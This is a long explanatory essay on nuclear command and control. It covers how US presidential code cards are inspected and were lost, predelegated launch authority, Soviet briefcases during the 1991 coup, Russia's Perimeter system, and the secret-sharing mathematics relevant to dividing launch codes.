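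Betts and Waxman propose adding a second check when a president wants to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair thinks this would help against hackers who fake a presidential command, but both officials have to be reachable. He reports that in exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, the conference call often failed to reach key advisers in time. A first strike usually leaves time to find them, which is probably why the proposal covers only first use.

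News reports often give the card powers it doesn't have. The briefcase had an ordinary combination, at least in the 1960s, and the military aides knew it, but CBS News' *Oops! Did Pres. Clinton Misplace Nuclear Codes?* says the card opens the briefcase. The National Security Archive thinks a 1967 book on Kennedy's assassination was probably wrong to put launch codes inside the briefcase, because the Pentagon held those codes closely.

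*Gold Codes* (2018), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article, says that anyone reading the card must first snap an opaque plastic cover, and that some of the card's codes are meaningless, so the president must remember where the real one is. This is weak evidence, but the design would make sense. If the card had ten codes, a thief would have one chance in ten of reading out the right one, and a wrong answer would alert the war room. A president woken in the middle of the night might also pick the wrong code.

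### The aide, the satchels and the change at noon

The aide who carries the president's briefcase, officially the Presidential Emergency Satchel, is usually a major or a lieutenant commander. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the "Football" That Follows the President Everywhere* traces the satchel to the Cuban missile crisis, but Burr cites photographs of naval aides carrying a locked satchel in 1957. The satchel weighed about 30 pounds in 1963 and about 45 by the 1990s. Burr and Knight-Boyle report that it contains communications equipment, but a caption to Blair's 2018 article says it does not.

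In Kennedy's time, warrant officers carried the satchel on trips, but only the more senior military aides knew the combination to open it. When Kennedy was shot in Dallas, Warrant Officer Ira Gearhart took the satchel to the hospital room where Vice President Lyndon Johnson was. Johnson had earlier sent back a satchel that Kennedy's aides offered him, and he learned how the system worked from an aide on the flight to Washington.

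Carter closed this gap by assigning a satchel to his vice president, Walter Mondale, and later presidents have done the same. The National Security Archive's *The Presidential "Football" From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023) adds that a satchel stayed permanently at Mondale's official residence. Today I Found Out's *Briefcase of Armageddon* reports that there are now three satchels, with the third kept at the White House as a spare. The vice president may use one only after taking over the president's powers.

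A new president receives a briefing and a set of codes shortly before the inauguration, and the power to use them passes at noon. Donald Trump did not attend the January 2021 inauguration, so the usual handover could not take place. The Independent's *Did Bill Clinton really 'lose' the nuclear codes as Trump claimed* reports that a second satchel went to Joe Biden and that the Pentagon switched off Trump's codes at noon, so his old card would have been useless even if he had kept it.

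Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, suggested to Clinton in 1994 that they both give up their nuclear briefcases, arguing that modern communications had made them unnecessary. Clinton thought the briefcase was an important symbol of civilian control. When Yeltsin tried again in 1997, the American diplomat Strobe Talbott replied that it was better for presidents to keep the briefcases than "to have the function assigned to a computer somewhere or to anyone else".

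The drawback of this choice is that people lose things. The intelligence historian Christopher Andrew, quoted in The Hill's *Of biscuits and footballs*, blames the designers for making the card look like a credit card, which most people have lost at some time. A president could memorize a code that never changed instead of carrying a card, but a single leak would compromise that code for good.

### Shelton's account

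General Hugh Shelton was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, from 1997 to 2001. He says in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?* that a Pentagon official went to the White House every 30 days to look at the president's codes and confirm they were current. Every four months, the official replaced them.

At one replacement of the codes, "around the year 2000", the president's aide told the official that neither he nor Clinton had them. Within minutes the Pentagon issued new codes and put them into force throughout the system. An investigation found that when the official had asked to see the codes at an earlier monthly check, the aide had left and returned to say that Clinton was carrying them, took them very seriously and was in an urgent meeting. The official didn't want to interrupt the president and agreed to look the next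 month. A different official came the next month and got the same answer, and this continued until the replacement was due.

Shelton and Defense Secretary William Cohen were terrified that the newspapers would report it. They changed the rule so that an official who is not shown the codes must wait until he sees them, no matter whom the president is meeting.

Some of the story is guesswork. Shelton writes that Clinton never had the codes and assumed the aide did, but he adds "I'm sure", which suggests that nobody asked Clinton. The Week's *Did Bill Clinton lose America's nuclear launch codes?* quotes the journalist Tom Ricks, who complained that Shelton doesn't really explain what happened or who knew. The schedule Shelton describes is hard to reconcile with Knight-Boyle's report that the code changes every day. Perhaps one card lists the codes for many days, or the practice has changed since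 2000.

Shelton says that without the codes the United States could not have fired back even at a thousand incoming missiles, but he may be overstating the problem. The officers in the war room might have recognized Clinton's voice, and the aide beside him could have vouched for him, though public documents don't show whether the rules let the officers accept that as proof of his identity. Even with new codes issued in minutes, the Pentagon would still have had to get them securely to the president, who might have had less than ten minutes to decide.

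### Patterson's account

From May 1996 until 1998, Robert "Buzz" Patterson, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, was one of the aides who carried Clinton's satchel. Patterson says Clinton himself lost the card, and says he found out on the morning in January 1998 when the newspapers broke the story of Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky.

Patterson's accounts of the loss differ. In a 2010 television interview transcribed by NewsBusters, he said Clinton first thought the card was upstairs, the staff searched the White House, and Clinton confessed hours later that he had lost it. In a later interview, *The Guy Who Carried the Nuclear Football* (Charters, 2018), Patterson said he had come to brief Clinton on nuclear procedures, and Clinton confessed as soon as he asked about the card. In a third version, reported by The Week, Patterson had come to exchange the old codes for new ones. The later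 interview may simply leave out the search, or Patterson may have lost track of the details after years of telling the story.

Patterson and Shelton both had reasons to tell the story as they did. Patterson first published his account in 2003 in *Dereliction of Duty*, which Publishers Weekly described as covering the familiar ground of conservative hostility to Clinton. He was also one of the aides, so he had a stake in whether an aide or the president was blamed. Shelton, as chairman, was responsible for the whole system of codes, including the officials who failed to insist on seeing them.

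Shelton says the two stories could describe the same loss. Another officer who had carried the satchel for Clinton said, "Maybe he lost them twice." Shelton was already chairman in January 1998, so his time in office doesn't show whether there were one or two losses. A single loss seems a little more likely, because Patterson says the Pentagon was "floored" in 1998, and it would be odd if officials had then gone on accepting excuses for two more years. But the accounts give dates two years apart and disagree on who admitted the loss and to whom.

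The two men agree that a card went missing, that nobody noticed at the time, and that the Pentagon replaced it. This much is probably true, because each was in a position to know, and their disagreement about who was at fault suggests that neither was repeating the other. As of 2022, according to The Independent, neither Clinton nor the government had confirmed either story. The public evidence can't show who lost the card, and Smithsonian Magazine adds to the confusion by reporting that Shelton blamed Clinton.

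### Why the loss lasted so long

The Pentagon could cancel a missing code in minutes, but this loss lasted for months because the inspection failed to detect it.

Part of the trouble was that the card had two possible holders. Knight-Boyle explains that some presidents carry it themselves and others leave it in the satchel. Either arrangement can work, but if nobody records which one applies, the president can believe that the aide has the card while the aide believes, or says, that the president has it. An official who hears "the president has it" can't check this without seeing the president.

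The officials also accepted the aide's word instead of looking at the card. Each was junior to the people he was inspecting and would have had to interrupt the president to check it. Because they took turns, the second official thought the excuse was new, though the first had heard it a month before. If each had logged the card as "not seen", two such entries in a row might have caused alarm.

Suppose the card is equally likely to disappear on any day. With a real inspection every 30 days, the loss goes unnoticed for 15 days on average and 30 at most. If inspections miss the loss and it is discovered only when the card is replaced after four months, the average is about 60 days and the maximum about 120. Shelton's change to the rule therefore cut the expected delay by about three quarters without any new equipment.

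Since replacing the code takes little effort, the Pentagon could go further and treat any card that an inspector can't see as lost. The inspector would have to bring a new card on every visit, because the president might still be carrying the old one, and canceling its code would make it useless. Some replacements would be unnecessary, but that would be a much smaller problem than months in which no order could be authenticated.

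Practice calls could also reveal a lost card if the president had to read out a code. The 1962 drills tested only whether the war room could set up a conference. If the card really has a cover that breaks when it is opened, each full test would use up a card. The president would then need a separate card for practice, and a successful drill would show only that the president still had that one.

### Other losses and separations

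The loss of Ronald Reagan's card is the best supported of the other stories. After a gunman shot him in March 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes, and the card ended up among his belongings. Accounts disagree on where it turned up. Burr and The Hill say it was in a shoe, Smithsonian Magazine says it was in a plastic bag, and Knight-Boyle says the FBI recovered it from a trash can. According to The Hill, FBI agents took it with the clothes as evidence, over the Secret Service's protests, and returned it two days later. Burr adds that the aide with the satchel had been left behind at the hotel where the shooting took place.

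The card could be lost without anyone being careless, because the doctors were saving Reagan's life, the agents were collecting evidence, and neither group's normal procedures made an exception for it. Reagan could not have used the card during surgery. The gap would have been more serious afterwards, if he was well enough to give an order while the FBI still had it. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon had canceled the code and given him another by then.

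There is much less evidence for the story that Carter left his card in a suit that went to the dry cleaners. Burr states it as fact, but his footnote leads to an article in The Hill about a talk Andrew gave in 2017. The article reports the story without naming a witness. Knight-Boyle calls it a rumor, and ABC News described it in 2010 as an old tale that nobody would confirm or deny. The story may be true, but none of these sources adds evidence for it.

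Presidents have also become separated from the satchel. The best documented case is from 24 April 1999, when Clinton left a NATO meeting in Washington unexpectedly and his aide had to cross the city without him. According to The Hill, this took about half an hour. Tyrrell says in *Code Facts* that he told the same story in a hostile 2007 book about Clinton. A reader's review on ThriftBooks cites a BBC report from two days after the incident, and a report that early is better evidence than a later memoir. The Hill also says Gerald Ford left his aide aboard Air Force One on a trip to Paris, but that story appears to rest on Andrew alone.

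Other separations were not the president's doing. Patterson told Charters that at a summit in the Philippines, local police and soldiers led him away with the satchel until the Secret Service intervened. Some separations were deliberate, as when Carter would not let the aide stay at his farm in Georgia and the aide slept ten miles away. At 60 miles an hour, the drive would have taken ten minutes, which might be all the time a president has for the whole decision.

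A president without the satchel is better off than one without the card. With the card and a secure telephone, he could identify himself and ask the officers on the call to describe the options. A president with only the satchel could read the options but would have no code to answer the challenge.

### Lost, stolen and copied cards

A lost card stops a real order from going through, and a stolen one also gives the thief a chance to impersonate the president. The thief would have to act before the Pentagon canceled the code, reach the war room through a trusted channel, and sound like the president to officers who expect to hear advisers on the same call. Like the message in the satchel of the 1960s, the card is useless until someone matches it with its counterpart at the Pentagon. George McNally, a former head of White House communications, compared that message to half of a torn dollar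 bill.

Copying is harder to detect than theft, because the president still has the card:

| What happened to the card | Can the president give an order? | Can someone else try to? | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | No | No | An inspector sees that it is missing |
| Stolen | No | Yes | An inspector sees that it is missing |
| Copied and put back | Yes | Yes | Scheduled replacement, or an inspector notices a broken cover |

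A monthly inspector who checks only that the right card is in the right place would not notice if someone had copied it. The Pentagon therefore also needs to replace the card every four months, even if none ever goes missing.

On 6 January 2021, a mob broke into the Capitol while Vice President Mike Pence was there. As Pence and his staff escaped down a staircase, a Coast Guard officer followed with the vice president's satchel, Burr writes. The rioters didn't get it. If they had, officers at the war room would have had every reason to suspect a call from them, because Pence had not taken over the president's powers.

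The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022) later examined what would happen if a satchel were lost, stolen or compromised. It was classified top secret, and the department released a heavily blacked-out copy in May 2024. One surviving heading says that compromised materials "cannot be used to launch nuclear weapons", which is consistent with what is publicly known about the card, but the reasons under it are blacked out. The report also says that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assured the Speaker of the House that there was "no chance" of an unauthorized launch, which is a stronger guarantee than the department's own definition of "prevent".

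The Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had sufficient procedures for alerting officials to a compromise and practiced them regularly. The staff also tests its emergency conference calls every month and records which connections succeed and which fail. A similar record of card checks would have helped the officials who repeatedly failed to see Clinton's card. But an alert can begin only after someone notices the loss, and the legible findings don't cover how quickly that would happen.

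Losing the satchel's handbook of strike options could do more lasting damage than losing the card. The Pentagon can replace a code in minutes, but a thief who photographed the handbook would know what the United States planned to attack, and changing those plans would take far longer.

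## Releasing codes when leaders or communications may be lost

If an attack kills the president or cuts the president off from the forces, someone else has to give the order to retaliate, and that person needs working codes. Donald Cotter, a Sandia engineer who had worked on code management in Europe, later said that spreading the codes widely could compromise control, but that codes held in only a few places might not survive an attack.

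The dilemma matters more because leaders may not have time to reach safety and sort out who is in charge. The president would have ten minutes or less to decide if a missile took 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, but the Congressional Research Service says one launched from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half that time. If detecting the attack, briefing the president and launching take the other 20 minutes, a 15-minute flight leaves no time to decide. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the attack hit or try to escape, "but not both".

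IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, says a president might have hours or days to make a nuclear decision in some circumstances.

### Authority given in advance

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without a specific order from him. Officials spent more than two years drafting the detailed instructions. Burr (2001) published them, with parts still blacked out, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven commanders held this authority from Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's.

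What a commander could do depended on the attack. The National Security Archive gives the main rules:

| The emergency | What the commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or missile submarines threaten the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them at sea or high in the air, without consulting the president |
| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against Soviet territory |
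| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States, and nobody can reach the president | Order an attack on Soviet territory, if he heads Strategic Air Command |

Before retaliating for an attack on the country or its forces, a commander had to "make every effort" consistent with preserving his command to consult the president. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that even if the president could not be reached, Strategic Air Command still had to authenticate the report of a nuclear attack by a procedure he had approved.

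Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions himself. He said in 1958 that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions and certify that they had shown them to no one else. But he accepted a large risk in the rule for forces overseas. Burr points out that this rule did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so a Soviet tank offensive in West Germany could have led an American general to use nuclear weapons first.

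Kennedy kept the instructions, and Johnson approved a revised version in March 1964 under the code name Furtherance. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the instructions applied if the Soviet Union made a surprise attack, nobody could reach the president or a successor, and someone had confirmed a nuclear explosion on American soil. Commanders could then attack every country allied with Moscow or Beijing. They were to spare Yugoslavia, though fallout from strikes on neighboring countries might have reached it.

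Requiring several conditions protects against a false alarm only if one accident can't satisfy them all. A single Soviet missile launched by mistake could have hit Washington, killed the president and met the requirement for a confirmed explosion. Declassified records in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) show that the orders called for a full response even to an accidental or conventional attack. In October 1968, Johnson changed these orders, which his adviser Walt Rostow called "dangerous." Commanders could now direct the response at one country, limit it if the attack was small or accidental, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

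Locks can't prevent misuse of authority given in advance. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander who may have to act alone must already have everything needed for a valid order, so subordinates would accept an unauthorized order as readily as an authorized one. The main safeguard is the commander's judgment, as it is for a British captain with a letter of last resort. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. None of the later declassified conditions for using advance authority would have allowed this.

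Feaver and Geers still think that delegation has advantages over waiting for a legal successor. Establishing who the successor is could be slow in a nuclear war, and few people in the line of succession would know the war plans. Even the White House did not follow the line strictly. According to notes from Johnson's March 1964 meeting with the Joint Chiefs, the power would go to the defense secretary if there was no vice president, although the Speaker of the House was next by law.

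On paper, the commander's authority lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a successor. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. But nobody can recall a launched missile, and Feaver and Geers expect that returning authority to civilians would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

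The government keeps secret whether any of this authority survives. It reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the authority in 1976, but unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said in 1998 that parts of it still existed.

### Codes at alternate and airborne command posts

A commander who has authority but no codes can't get an order accepted, so the alternate command posts need codes too. The CSIS research institute describes a "thick line" of American command for peacetime and crises, and a "thin line" with fewer links that is meant to survive an attack. The thin line includes the Navy's E-6B aircraft, which can send launch commands by radio to Minuteman silos if an attack destroys the underground launch centers.

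Adding command posts improves the odds that one survives, but each extra post helps less than the one before. Suppose that a surprise attack has a 60% chance of destroying any given post, and that each post has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking its codes or sending a false order:

| Posts with codes | Chance that at least one survives | Yearly chance of a leak or false order |
|---|---|---|
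| 1 | 40% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 64% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 87% | 4 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 98% | 8 in 10,000 |

The chance that at least one post survives more than doubles when the number of posts rises from one to four. Going from four to eight adds another 11 percentage points but doubles the risk of misuse. An aircraft in flight is harder to hit than a building, so a few posts of different kinds should do better than many similar ones.

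Officers normally send the codes on an order from the president or a successor. Public documents don't show whether the officers in charge of an alternate post could ever send them on their own authority, or what would have to happen first. If they could, officers who mistook a failure of their own radios for the loss of Washington would be as dangerous as those who meant to disobey.

### Getting the codes back

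Recovering control is hardest after a small nuclear strike, because the president survives and wants no more launches. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes two kinds of American unlock code. Selective codes let crews fire particular missiles at particular targets, while universal codes let missile and submarine crews fire everything they have.

A president who orders a limited strike might have good reasons to release the universal code as well. The president may be about to board a helicopter, communications might fail, and a second attack might arrive before anyone can restore them. With the universal code, Strategic Command could order further strikes on its own. In effect, the president would be delegating authority in advance by sending a code instead of written instructions.

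Once the code is released, the Pentagon's command center or Strategic Command could send an order without the president's approval. A submarine crew that lost contact could fire its remaining missiles, and two crews in a Minuteman squadron could launch all 50 of theirs. Blair and colleagues worry mostly about garbled messages and about orders the president gave before the situation changed. They don't suggest that these officers want a war. Any estimate of how likely a president would be to release the universal code is guesswork.

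Even selective codes can outlast the decision they were meant for. If the president authorizes a backup strike in case the first one fails, the crews already have the codes for it. A submarine can pause after firing a missile and resume later without repeating all its preparations, so its crew might have to do little more than turn a key to launch the second strike.

To take back control for certain, the National Security Agency has to issue new codes and custodians have to install them. In 2020, Blair and colleagues said this often took a full day at a missile base, and that some submarines would need days or weeks to return to port. The Air Force has since begun changing missile codes remotely, which may have shortened the time at missile bases. If releasing a code takes five minutes and a submarine is two weeks from port, revoking the code takes about 4,000 times as long as releasing it.

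American bombs in Europe are easier to secure again after their codes are released, because custodians can relock and recode them on the spot. On a submarine, once the captain's key is out of its safe, only the crew can put it back. The president can order them to do so, but this works only if they receive the message and obey it. Unlock codes that expire might help, but the lock would need a reliable clock, and a real order that arrived late would fail.

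Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can combine tight control with the flexibility that a limited nuclear war requires, and they want the United States to rely less on limited strikes. They are right that faster recoding would only shorten the period of danger, but it would still be worth having because even a president who plans no limited strikes might be forced into one.

### Gorbachev's briefcase

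In the Soviet Union, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the military's General Staff each had a briefcase, called a Cheget, containing a terminal for authorizing a nuclear strike. Time magazine reported in 1992 that the Russian president's terminal worked only together with the defense minister's, and that a third terminal could replace either one.

The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* explains that the briefcases sent authorizing codes, which permit the General Staff to launch. The military held separate enabling codes, which make the missiles work. An unnamed Western analyst told the newspaper that most of the systems could "physically be enabled" without authorization. If so, the president could use the briefcase to authorize a launch but not to stop the generals from launching without him.

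The arrangement was tested in August 1991, when hard-line officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on holiday in Crimea. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony collected by the plotters' prosecutors. The officers who looked after Gorbachev's briefcase were in a guesthouse about 100 meters from where he was staying. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, they lost almost all their communications. A general involved in the plot told them that this was how it should be and that the outage would last 24 hours.

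In Moscow, the colonel responsible for the president's terminal learned about the break after 5 p.m. and, according to The Moscow Times, went home as usual. The next morning, after he had heard about the coup on the radio, a duty officer told him that a rockslide had cut the cable. The General Staff ordered the briefcase back to Moscow. The officers accompanying it erased the terminal's memory and flew there that evening in the president's plane.

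The plotters could separate Gorbachev from the system without stealing a code or breaking a lock. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran his telephone lines and guarded his gates, so it only had to give orders to its own staff.

Witnesses disagree about who could have launched Soviet missiles during the next three days:

- The colonel testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system.
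- Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the Soviet defense industry, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president.
- General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, said he had changed the codes so that none of the three briefcases worked, and that he was in complete control of the arsenal.
- Other accounts, cited by Tsypkin, say that operators switched off the two remaining briefcases and that the heads of the missile force, navy and air force agreed to block any order from the plotters.

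Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) believed that the plotters had all the launch codes. The later accounts are easier to reconcile if the briefcases were one route for an order and the General Staff had another. The colonel's calm on the first evening also suggests that he didn't think the country had lost its ability to retaliate. Moiseyev's story needs more caution, because he had supported the coup and afterwards had a strong reason to say that he had kept the weapons safe.

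Gorbachev regained his connection in the early hours of 22 August, after the coup had failed and he had returned to Moscow. Less than two weeks later, US Senator Sam Nunn asked him about nuclear control and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

Russia's later presidents moved their bodyguards and telephone lines from the KGB's successor to a service that answers directly to the president. As far as Tsypkin could tell in 2004, they did not change the nuclear command system. Handovers of the nuclear briefcase also became more orderly. Boris Yeltsin gave it to his prime minister before heart surgery in 1996 and took it back as soon as he woke from the anesthetic.

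### Perimeter

The briefcases work only if a leader is alive to use them, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in case an attack killed the leadership. Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Soviet plans since the early 1970s had relied mainly on retaliating after an attack had landed, which required reserve command posts and several ways to send an order. When early-warning systems detected an attack, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which made the system ready to act later but did not launch an attack.

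According to most published accounts, officers in a deep bunker could fire command missiles only if three conditions were met. The system had to have received the preliminary command, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the leadership had to be lost. The missiles would fly over the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving weapons. The officers were therefore custodians of a launch order already stored in the command missiles.

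Accounts differ on how much those officers had to decide. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead or cut off. Blair linked the system to a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it "wasn't fully automatic" and that the bunker officers were a "human firewall". Hoffman added that people disagree about whether such officers would stop to think or follow their training.

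Hoffman thought the system existed to relieve the pressure on aging leaders. A leader who sees a possible attack on a radar screen can issue the preliminary command and wait, knowing that retaliation will follow if the attack is real. If the radar was wrong, no explosions follow and nothing launches. Perimeter could therefore reduce the risk of a war caused by a false alarm. But a leader might give the preliminary command too readily, and an accident or a small attack might then cause explosions and cut the telephone lines. Restoring contact would remove one of the conditions, but the sources don't explain how leaders cancel a preliminary command or replace the codes in the command missiles.

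In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used Russian procurement records to show large-scale building work at a command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. Podvig accepts that Russia has completed a significant upgrade there but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia had never switched the system off. He sees nothing in the records to suggest that the system's basic principles have changed.

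Khodorkovsky (2026), an exiled opponent of the Russian government, reports a more alarming claim in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*. He cites one of Perimeter's developers as saying that the modernized system can launch without a final human decision, once someone has activated it in the right mode. A developer might well know, but construction records can't confirm it. If the claim is true, the bunker officers are no longer a safeguard in that mode, and a launch depends entirely on the sensors and on whoever gives the preliminary command.

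### Measuring whether an order gets through

The United States estimates how reliably its forces can meet the "always" half of the always/never rule. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction requires each armed service to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message and complete every step needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. Timing starts when headquarters transmits the message and ends when the weapon is released. In between, crews decode and authenticate the order and enter any unlock codes.

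Where possible, a missile flight test should begin with a practice order, so that one test covers the message, the crew and the missile. The Air Force also runs simulated Minuteman launches twice a year, in which crews turn their keys but the missile stays in its silo. Under the instruction, radio contact between the silos and the aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles is graded over the past 12 months. A rate of 99% is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. If the rate means the share of 450 silos that respond, about 5 silos fail to respond at 99% and 18 at 96%.

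The results and the required number of tests are secret. An evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that crews fail less than 1% of the time. Flight tests alone could not supply that many, which may be why the instruction lets the services add results from realistic training exercises.

The services also choose their own way of averaging. Suppose crews passed 95 of 100 tests in earlier years and 16 of 20 this year. A service that averaged over all years would report 92.5%, even though this year's rate was a worrying 80%. Strategic Command has to approve the method, but Hayes doubts that it can combine results from different services into one meaningful number.

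His main criticism is that Strategic Command measures the reliability of orders but ignores it when calculating the chance that a weapon will reach its target. In his example, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85% of the time. The combined chance is 76.5%, but a planner who considers only the missile would use 90%.

Hayes also argues that peacetime tests reveal little about how communications would perform in a nuclear war, drawing on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defense secretary. Carter thought that a single probability of getting a message through would be meaningless, because communications would keep changing as explosions disturbed radio waves, aircraft moved out of range and generators ran out of fuel. An order might reach nearly everyone if sent in the first five minutes, but almost no one if sent six hours later. In 2019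 General John Hyten, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, a period when nobody was attacking the network.

The instruction's measure starts from a valid order, so it can't count orders that should never have been sent. A command post that sent the universal unlock code by mistake could still get a perfect score if every crew received the message and carried it out on time.

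## Dividing a key mathematically, and how shared control fails

Custodians of nuclear codes could guard against losing a code by keeping more copies, but each extra copy could leak. In 1979 mathematicians found a method that partly solves this problem, called *secret sharing*. It turns a key into several numbers, called shares, and each holder gets one. In a t-of-n threshold scheme, any t of the n holders can recover the key, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

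### Why halves are not enough

Cutting a code in half leaves each holder with far fewer digits to guess, as with the split four-digit codes in Europe. *Nuclear Command and Control* points out that a halved key has to be twice as long to stay equally strong against a dishonest holder. Losing either half also makes the whole code unusable.

Splitting the code by addition fixes the first defect, in the same way that a random conversion number could hide the combination of an American submarine's safe. Ann gets a random number and Ben gets the number he must add to hers to make the code, so neither can learn anything about the code alone. Banks manage the keys for cash machines in much this way. Chaum's *How to Keep a Secret Alive* traces the idea to a 1970 report by Horst Feistel of IBM, who used binary digits.

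But if Ben loses his number, Ann's is useless. One remedy is to split the code separately for every pair of holders. With three people this takes three splits, and each person keeps two numbers. The method soon becomes impractical for larger groups. *How to Share a Secret*, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, illustrates this with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open and each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

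### A line modulo a prime

Shamir's solution relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. In this example the prime is 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. The secret is 42. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, 60, and adds it once for Ann, twice for Ben and three times for Carla:

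| Holder | Calculation | Share (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 42 + 60 = 102 | 5 |
| Ben | 42 + 120 = 162 | 65 |
| Carla | 42 + 180 = 222 | 28 |

Ann and Ben can see that the line rises by 60 from her share to his. They go back one step from Ann's share, subtracting 60 from 5 to get –55, and add 97 to get the secret, 42. Ann and Carla are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 23. They can't halve 23 evenly, so they add 97, which makes no difference to the remainder, and halve the total, 120, to get the same slope of 60. Ben and Carla can find the secret too.

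Ann can't learn anything about the secret from her share alone. If the secret were 0, a slope of 5 would produce her share, and if it were 1, a slope of 4 would. Exactly one slope fits each of the 97 possible secrets, so all of them remain equally likely, however powerful her computer. This depends on using remainders. In ordinary arithmetic Ann's share would be 102, and since the slope is at most 96, she would know that the secret was at least 6.

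A real key needs a much larger prime, but the steps are the same. To require three holders, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and larger thresholds use curves that take more points. Each share is only as long as the secret.

George Blakley published a different scheme a few months before Shamir. In its simplest form, each holder gets a line on a flat surface, all the lines cross at one point, and the position of that point encodes the secret. Chaum had described a clumsier method in February 1979, and later called Blakley's and Shamir's schemes "far more elegant".

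### Looking after the shares

The scheme's organizer can issue new shares without changing the secret. Suppose the organizer keeps the secret at 42 but picks a new slope of 13, which gives Ann 55, Ben 68 and Carla 81. A thief who copied Ann's old share and then steals Ben's new one will combine 5 with 68 and get 39 instead of 42. Shamir recommends frequent changes for this reason. These changes protect the secret only if holders destroy their old shares, because any two old shares still give 42.

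Chaum worked out how to replace a holder who dies or disappears. Each holder divides their share among the others in advance, under the same threshold. If Carla is gone, Ann and Ben can pass their pieces of her share to a newcomer, who reconstructs it. The replacement has to happen while enough holders remain, so somebody has to notice each loss promptly.

A holder can also enter a wrong share, by accident or on purpose. If Ben types 66 instead of 65, he and Ann get 41, with no sign in the calculation that it is wrong. If Carla adds her share, they can see that the three points don't lie on a line, but not whose is wrong. A fourth holder's share would show that it was Ben's, because the other three points would line up and his would not.

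### Did nuclear command inspire the mathematics?

*Nuclear Command and Control* says that nuclear command helped inspire secret sharing, and presents the technique as the answer to American fears in the late 1970s that an attack on the leadership would leave the weapons intact but useless. The 1979 papers offer little support for the claim that nuclear command was an inspiration. Besides the cabinet, Shamir's main example is a company that signs its checks digitally. Chaum was designing computer systems that rival groups could all trust. The Office of Naval Research supported Shamir's work, but it also funded a great deal of general mathematics.

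The claim fits the following decade much better. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, had led the group that developed the first permissive action link for the American stockpile, according to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, calls threshold schemes "a natural generalization" of the two-man rule for nuclear weapons and lists what else real users would need.

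One requirement was that shared control reflect rank. If any two colonels or any three majors can recover the launch code for a missile, then one colonel and two majors should be able to as well. Separate schemes for the colonels and the majors would not allow this. Shamir had suggested giving senior people more shares. In his example, a company's president has three shares, each vice president two and each executive one, and any three shares are enough to sign a check. Simmons objected that the most senior people would then have the most secret material to guard.

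*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a geometrical alternative in which everyone holds a single point. The code is a point on an axis. Each cabinet minister gets a point on a line through the code, and each general gets a point on a plane that contains the line. Two ministers can find the line. Three generals, or one minister and two generals, can find the plane. The line and the plane both meet the axis at the code.

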